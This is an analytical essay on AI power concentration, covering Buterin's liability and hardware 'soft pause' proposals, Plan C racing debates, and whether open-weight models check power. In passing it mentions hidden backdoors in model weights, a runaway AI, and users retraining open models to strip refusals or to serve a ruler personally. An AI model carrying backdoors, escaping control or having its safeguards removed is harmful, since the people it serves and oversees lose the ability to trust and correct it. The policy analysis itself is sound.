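Of the objections to the 2023 essay, Buterin found the one about timing most compelling. If strong AI were half a century away, people could build all these defences first. But if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, somebody also has to slow the dangerous work down. He proposes two measures in response.

The first is legal liability for harm. Buterin would put most of it on users, since they decide what an AI does, but would include the companies that offer or develop the models because many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe. He also suggests making people liable if an AI takes over their equipment while causing catastrophic harm, which would give every owner of a computer system or biology lab a reason to secure it. This fits d/acc because it encourages defence everywhere without a central planner. But a company can't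 lose more than it owns, so liability deters disasters much less than it deters ordinary accidents. It also doesn't restrain militaries or others above the law, as Buterin acknowledges, and anyone who succeeded in seizing power would be above the law too.

If liability isn't enough, Buterin would add the ability to impose a "soft pause", cutting the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that allows the hardware to run only with three weekly signatures from major international bodies, at least one of them unconnected to any military. Consumer devices would be exempt. The same signatures would apply to all industrial hardware, so nobody could authorize one machine without authorizing every other.

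How large a setback would this be? With Epoch AI's baseline of fourfold growth in training runs each year, cutting compute by 90% or 99% returns it to its level of

$$\frac{\log 10}{\log 4} \approx 1.7 \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{\log 100}{\log 4} \approx 3.3$$

years earlier. The setback to AI itself would be smaller, because models that already exist could run on the remaining chips and researchers could go on improving their methods. A runaway AI would, however, have far fewer chips to run on, and Buterin thinks this could decide whether humans manage to stop it. The weekly schedule is a weakness here. Machines that received their signatures just before an emergency would run for almost another week.

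The soft pause brings back some central control, because it creates three institutions with power over every large data centre on Earth. But they can't use that power to train a model, command an army, or give a favoured company more compute than its rivals. The machines keep running only if all three agree, so any one of them can stop everything. This arrangement is much less dangerous than a consortium like MAGIC, which would own the most powerful AI.

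A signatory could still threaten to withhold its signature unless it got something in return. As hospitals and banks depend more on AI, that threat becomes more frightening and the pause becomes harder to use for its real purpose. Requiring only two of the three signatures would weaken the threat, but then two signatories could keep the machines running over the third's objection.

Secret exemptions would be worse. Suppose industrial hardware provides 95% of the world's compute, and one government has secretly obtained unlocked hardware amounting to 2% of the total. Once a pause begins, only that 2% and the consumer devices' 5% are still running. The government's share has risen from one-fiftieth to

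$$\frac{2}{2+5} \approx 29\%,$$

and it has the only large data centres in operation. A pause meant to prevent a monopoly would have created one. Buterin proposes random inspections and thinks that building the rule into hardware makes exemptions difficult. Those inspections would have to cover military sites and chip factories, which governments will resist. The all-or-nothing design limits abuse by the people who sign, but it doesn't restrain whoever makes the chips.

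Buterin contrasts the scheme with Aschenbrenner's idea that the United States should win the race and then make China accept limits on its compute. He thinks limits should apply to everyone equally, which would take the hard work of cooperating. He also calls both of his measures temporary and admits that they have gaps. He estimates that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today, so the exemption for consumer devices can't work forever, and the pause is only useful if people spend it building defences.

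### Attacks without a timely defence

Some attacks may be impossible to defend against. Better air filters, for example, don't help much if anyone can make a weapon that filters can't stop. Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", technologies that could destroy civilization and would be trivial to make if people knew how. He finds d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist. If some do, he considers it a good start that leaves out the main problem, which is how to avoid discovering them.

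This is a serious gap, and it would count equally against anything that spreads knowledge quickly. But a central project could also discover such a recipe, and would then be the only group to have it. Enforcing ignorance everywhere might also require the kind of surveillance Buterin fears. Nobody knows whether these recipes exist, so it's hard to say how much power people should give up to avoid them.

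More often a defence exists but people need time to install it. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read AI newsletter, reports in *AI #197* that in late 2026 the US government and eight companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography after recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Anyone can adopt the new encryption, which fits the spirit of d/acc. But Mowshowitz warns that some discoveries of this kind could have terrifying consequences if closed American models did not have a large lead. A lead lets defenders upgrade before attackers catch up, provided that whoever holds it warns everyone else and doesn't exploit the weakness first.

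### Buterin's position in 2026

In March 2026 Buterin debated Guillaume Verdon, who founded Extropic and, under the name Beff Jezos, became a leading voice of effective accelerationism, or e/acc. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026) summarizes e/acc as the view that progress is the only path forward and should go faster. According to Coinlive, Buterin said that AGI would be safer if it arrived in eight years rather than four. He thought a four-year delay was worthwhile and a 400-year delay was unacceptable, but he questioned whether humanity can choose the slower path. By November he supported slowing the race to build AI data centres, according to Francis (2026) in *Crypto Bubble Check*.

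Later that month, Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, criticized the writer Scott Alexander for wanting to keep open a "Plan C" that many safety-minded people find attractive. Under this plan, the AI companies that care most about safety race ahead, pause at the last moment to make their AI safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. (Alexander would still prefer a global pause, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*.) Buterin thinks this amounts to openly seeking dominance, because in both cases people who consider themselves the good guys accelerate to get there first.

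Buterin's test is whether the world would be better if everyone followed the same rule. If several labs adopt Plan C, each may see the others as a threat it must beat, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), and all of them gain a reason for secrecy. This is a good argument against Plan C as a general policy, but it is less useful to a lab that believes its rivals will race whatever it does, which is the situation Alexander has in mind. Buterin claims only medium confidence in his views.

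Buterin still wants defensive tools to be widely available, and has some sympathy for open-weight labs. He also suggests a "transparent sandbox" that would physically split a model's weights between jurisdictions, so that no single organization could easily control all of them. Like the three signatures, this could give several parties a veto without giving any of them sole control. But the weights can only be split after they have been trained, so the developer could keep a full copy unless outsiders monitored the training itself.

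## Open-weight models as a check on power

Buterin has suggested that if the most advanced AI research were banned, any AI that remained legal might have to be open source. Others treat open release as the main protection against a monopoly, arguing that no small group can have exclusive use of a model anyone can download.

"Open weights" and "open source" mean different things, although companies often blur them. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires developers to release the code and information about the training data as well as the weights, and to let people use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025). Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none met the data requirement.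 Full openness is possible, since a Swiss public consortium has released a model with its data and training code. People who have only the weights can run and change a model, but they can't retrace how its developer made it.

The case for open weights as a check on power has four steps:

1. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so the developer can't later take the capability away.
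2. People with a copy don't need permission to use it, and no company can cut off a newspaper or an opposition party.
3. Outsiders can examine the model for hidden biases instead of trusting the developer's account.
4. Closed developers have to compete with free weights, which keeps prices down and makes it costly to reserve capable AI for a few customers.

Some advocates of open models make this argument directly, though many talk mainly about innovation. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, writes about a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that builds its own speech models. He stresses that such users own their AI and asked nobody's permission. He thinks closed AI companies are repeating an earlier attempt by one company to "own the front door to the web". Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023)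 that strict licensing of AI models would itself concentrate power by leaving the strongest models to the few organisations allowed to build them.

### Equal weights, unequal compute

A developer can't delete released weights from other people's computers, but it can decline to publish its next model, and the old one becomes less useful as closed models improve. Governments can also forbid companies to host a model. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against one.

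The cost of chips is an obstacle to the second step. In a developer survey by Mozilla and SlashData, the most common complaint about open models was the cost of infrastructure or compute, named by 27% of respondents. Models that fit on smaller hardware are also weaker. On the benchmark index that Mozilla used, the best open model was three points behind the best closed model in September 2026. The best model that fits on one server was ten points behind, and the best that fits on a single chip was 23 points behind.

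People with the same model can still have unequal power, because some can run many more copies of it than others. Suppose a ministry and a citizens' group both download an AI that can do a skilled analyst's work. If the ministry has enough chips to run 100,000 copies and the group has enough for 20, the ministry's AI workforce is 5,000 times as large. This matters more for some jobs than for others. Twenty analysts may be enough to go through a budget and find missing money, but they can't match a ministry that reads every citizen's messages or searches all the country's software for flaws.

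*Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, a 2024 *Nature* paper by David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West, argues that openness alone doesn't disturb the concentration of power in AI. The paper acknowledges that openness lets people inspect, reuse and build on models. But a few large companies still dominate computing power, and they have advantages in the other things needed to train a new model: data, the human labour that prepares it, and the software frameworks that other developers rely on.

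Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, has had trouble with compute too. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own chips. Most people will use a large open model by renting it from one of these hosts. A host can refuse a customer, but the customer can then rent the same model from another host, which is impossible when one company keeps the weights. The second step therefore still holds in a weaker form, as long as several independent companies own large data centres.

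Inspection helps less than the third step implies. Anyone can study Kimi's weights, but that reveals nothing about the closed model an army or rival lab is using, where a secret loyalty would matter most. Even with the weights, an inspector could miss a backdoor, because the weights are an enormous list of numbers and the inspector may not know which phrase triggers the backdoor. The bigger benefit may be that outsiders get a capable tool that the company under suspicion doesn't control. For example, a court could use an open model to look for bias in a closed system's advice.

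Open-weight models compete with closed ones on price. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that the model cost half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at its launch in October. OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Sol cost the same as Kimi, though, so rivalry between closed labs produces some of this pressure by itself. Open weights add protection against a seller that raises its prices, because another host can offer the same model for less. That protection doesn't extend to the newest abilities. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, describes them as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Price competition also doesn't give outsiders access to a model that its developer refuses to sell.

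### How far behind open models are

All four steps are more useful if the downloadable models are nearly as good as the closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open model's lag by finding the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same benchmark score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

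The gap in cybersecurity is larger. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months as of October 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two slightly older open models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found a gap of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

Three months may understate Kimi's lag. A downloaded model doesn't improve by itself, so its lag grows by a day every day. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. Tests whose questions are public may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones.

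More importantly for the question of power, Raschka measures how far open models trail the models that closed labs sell, but labs can also use models they don't sell. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at both companies worry their internal models are too powerful ever to release. If a lab's staff are three months ahead of its customers, they are about six months ahead of people using Kimi. If the labs stopped releasing their best models, open models would appear to catch up, even if the labs' internal models kept improving.

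A lag in months is also a poor measure of power when the speed of progress changes. The Epoch Capabilities Index merges many benchmarks into one scale, and by Epoch AI's estimate the best score on it had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a three-month lag amounts to

$$14 \times \tfrac{3}{12} = 3.5\ \text{points}.$$

If progress doubles in speed, the same three-month lag amounts to

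$$28 \times \tfrac{3}{12} = 7\ \text{points}.$$

Open developers would be keeping up by the calendar, yet their users would be twice as far behind in capability.

The measured gaps have been wider than this simple arithmetic suggests. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that a three-month lag corresponded to about seven points, not 3.5. In May 2026, it found an average lag of four months and a gap of eight points. A likely reason is that closed models improve in jumps. When a new closed model overtakes an open one, the lag in months starts at zero, but the gap in points is already large.

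Index points don't translate directly into power, but the length of tasks that a model can complete gives some idea of what a gap means. Using data from the evaluator METR, Mozilla estimates that open models trail by 4.4 months and that the task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks

$$2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74$$

times as long. If the doubling time halved and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would rise to about 3.

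Mozilla also finds that open models have been improving faster than closed ones on this measure, doubling every 3.9 months. If that continued, they would close the gap. But Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could pull ahead by continually training their models on user feedback, which developers who only publish weights don't receive.

Open-weight models restrain a leading lab most when progress is steady and least when it is accelerating, which is also when a small group would have the best chance of seizing power.

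### Arming rivals and criminals

In a footnote to Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner objects to open-sourcing everything. He argues that China would get American superintelligence for free and could then outbuild the United States while taking less care. He says every rogue state and terrorist group would also get the means to make terrible new weapons. He compares open-sourcing everything to having no government at all, which he thinks is more likely to end in tyranny or destruction than in freedom.

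Aschenbrenner's point about China follows from the inequality of compute. If two countries have the same weights, the one with more chips and power stations has the advantage. It would also make little sense to guard weights in a secure state project and then publish them. For now, though, much of the sharing goes from China to the United States, because the best open models are Chinese. He also predicted that open source would matter less near AGI, because the cost of data centres would leave only two or three leading players. He was right that volunteers wouldn't be building frontier models, but large companies have continued to publish models only months behind the frontier.

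In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that criminals had been combining automated hacking tools with cheap, capable open models, or with access to closed models bought from illegal resellers (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before. But the NCSC found that they exploited no new weaknesses, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

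This is fairly reassuring about the models of 2026, and it supports Buterin's view that people should spend more on defence. It is less reassuring about organisations that neglect the basics, or about flaws that they can't fix in time. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. Even users who install updates promptly would be vulnerable until the update arrived.

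The next models will be better at hacking. On December 1, the NCSC warned of a "significant step up" after two AI models solved AISI's hardest hacking test, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). If open models still trail by four to seven months, anyone may be able to download a comparable model between April and July 2027.

Some people reply that it is too late to keep these abilities from attackers. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that open models have caught up enough that restricting closed ones such as Anthropic's Mythos is pointless. That seems premature, because CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at cyber tasks when it came out but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The reply also applies only to abilities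 that attackers already have, so it does not justify publishing the next, more dangerous model.

Biology is a harder case because people can't patch their bodies the way they patch software. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes tests by SaferAI, a safety non-profit, in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology. Developers can train an open model to refuse such tasks, but users can retrain it to comply, and no lab can then intervene.

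The freedom to run and modify an open model without its developer's control is useful to dictators as well as terrorists. Anthropic can close the account of a customer who wants Claude's help with a coup, but nobody can cut off a president who has downloaded an open model and trained it to be loyal to the president personally. Open weights thus make it harder for one lab to dominate everyone, but they can also help a ruler with enough chips dominate a country.

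### Releasing later or to fewer people

Aschenbrenner accepts the open release of models that are a couple of years behind the frontier. He expects developers to publish them, which would spread the benefits of AI broadly. At 14 points a year, a two-year delay equals 28 points on Epoch's index, eight times as much as the three-month lag. Defenders would have time to fix the flaws that a new model can find before criminals got a copy of it. But a model that far behind would be a weaker check on power, because it would do little to restrain a group using the latest one. The delay would also be difficult to impose on developers in other countries. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027" Don't Include Open Source AI* argues that global limits on open models would be neither quick nor easy to enforce.

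Another possibility is to make a developer that has pulled far ahead sell some of its weights to rivals. The law could require it to sell any model trained with at least ten times less effective compute than its best one. Effective compute is compute adjusted for better training methods. Suppose that compute for the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, as in Epoch's baseline, and that better methods triple what each unit of it can achieve. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year, and a tenfold gap takes

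$$\frac{\log 10}{\log 12} \approx 0.93\ \text{years}$$

to cross, or about 11 months. If progress doubled in speed, so that effective compute grew 144-fold a year, the same gap would take about five and a half months. The rivals' lag would shrink just when a fixed delay would allow the difference in capability to widen.

Such a rule would seldom matter now, because open models are already less than 11 months behind, but it would matter if one lab pulled far ahead or if open releases stopped. Selling to a few vetted companies would also keep the weights from terrorists, unless someone stole them from a buyer. The public would still depend on those buyers, but it could choose among several.

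Enforcement is the weak point, because a leading private developer ordered to help its rivals might be powerful enough to ignore the order, much as Forethought fears a centralized project would ignore the checks on it. The government would have to pass the law and work out how to measure effective compute well before it needed either.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

Open weights are a check on power only while someone keeps publishing good ones. Few organisations do, and most of them are in China. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many AI models, had open weights in August 2026, and that Chinese companies built seven of those eight.

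Companies also change their minds about openness. Chatham House recounts how OpenAI began with openness as part of its identity but later moved to closed systems, and how the French company Mistral declined to release its Mistral Large model openly in early 2024. Mistral published the weights of Large 4 in October 2026, so the change isn't always permanent. Opening a model often suits a company that is behind or short of compute, because outsiders can spread the model further than the company could alone. A company that gets ahead has less reason to release its models openly, so voluntary release is an unreliable check on the leader.

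American policy may also reduce the supply of open-weight models. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese labs had been using such data centres abroad to get around limits on importing chips. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

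Suppose each major Kimi release is two months behind on the day it comes out. Just before the next release, people using Kimi would be eight months behind if releases are six months apart, or 14 months behind if they are a year apart. Other open developers would fill some of the gap, though the Chinese ones may face the same shortage. The rule may well slow China's military use of AI, but it would also weaken some of the strongest outside competition facing American labs.

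More Western releases would reduce this dependence. Amazon's Ergo is a start, although Amazon could stop publishing weights whenever it suited its business. Governments could also pay for open models, as Switzerland has, and require developers to publish the weights in return. Public funding would matter most if commercial developers stopped releasing their models, but a government that wanted to keep the best AI for itself could end the funding.
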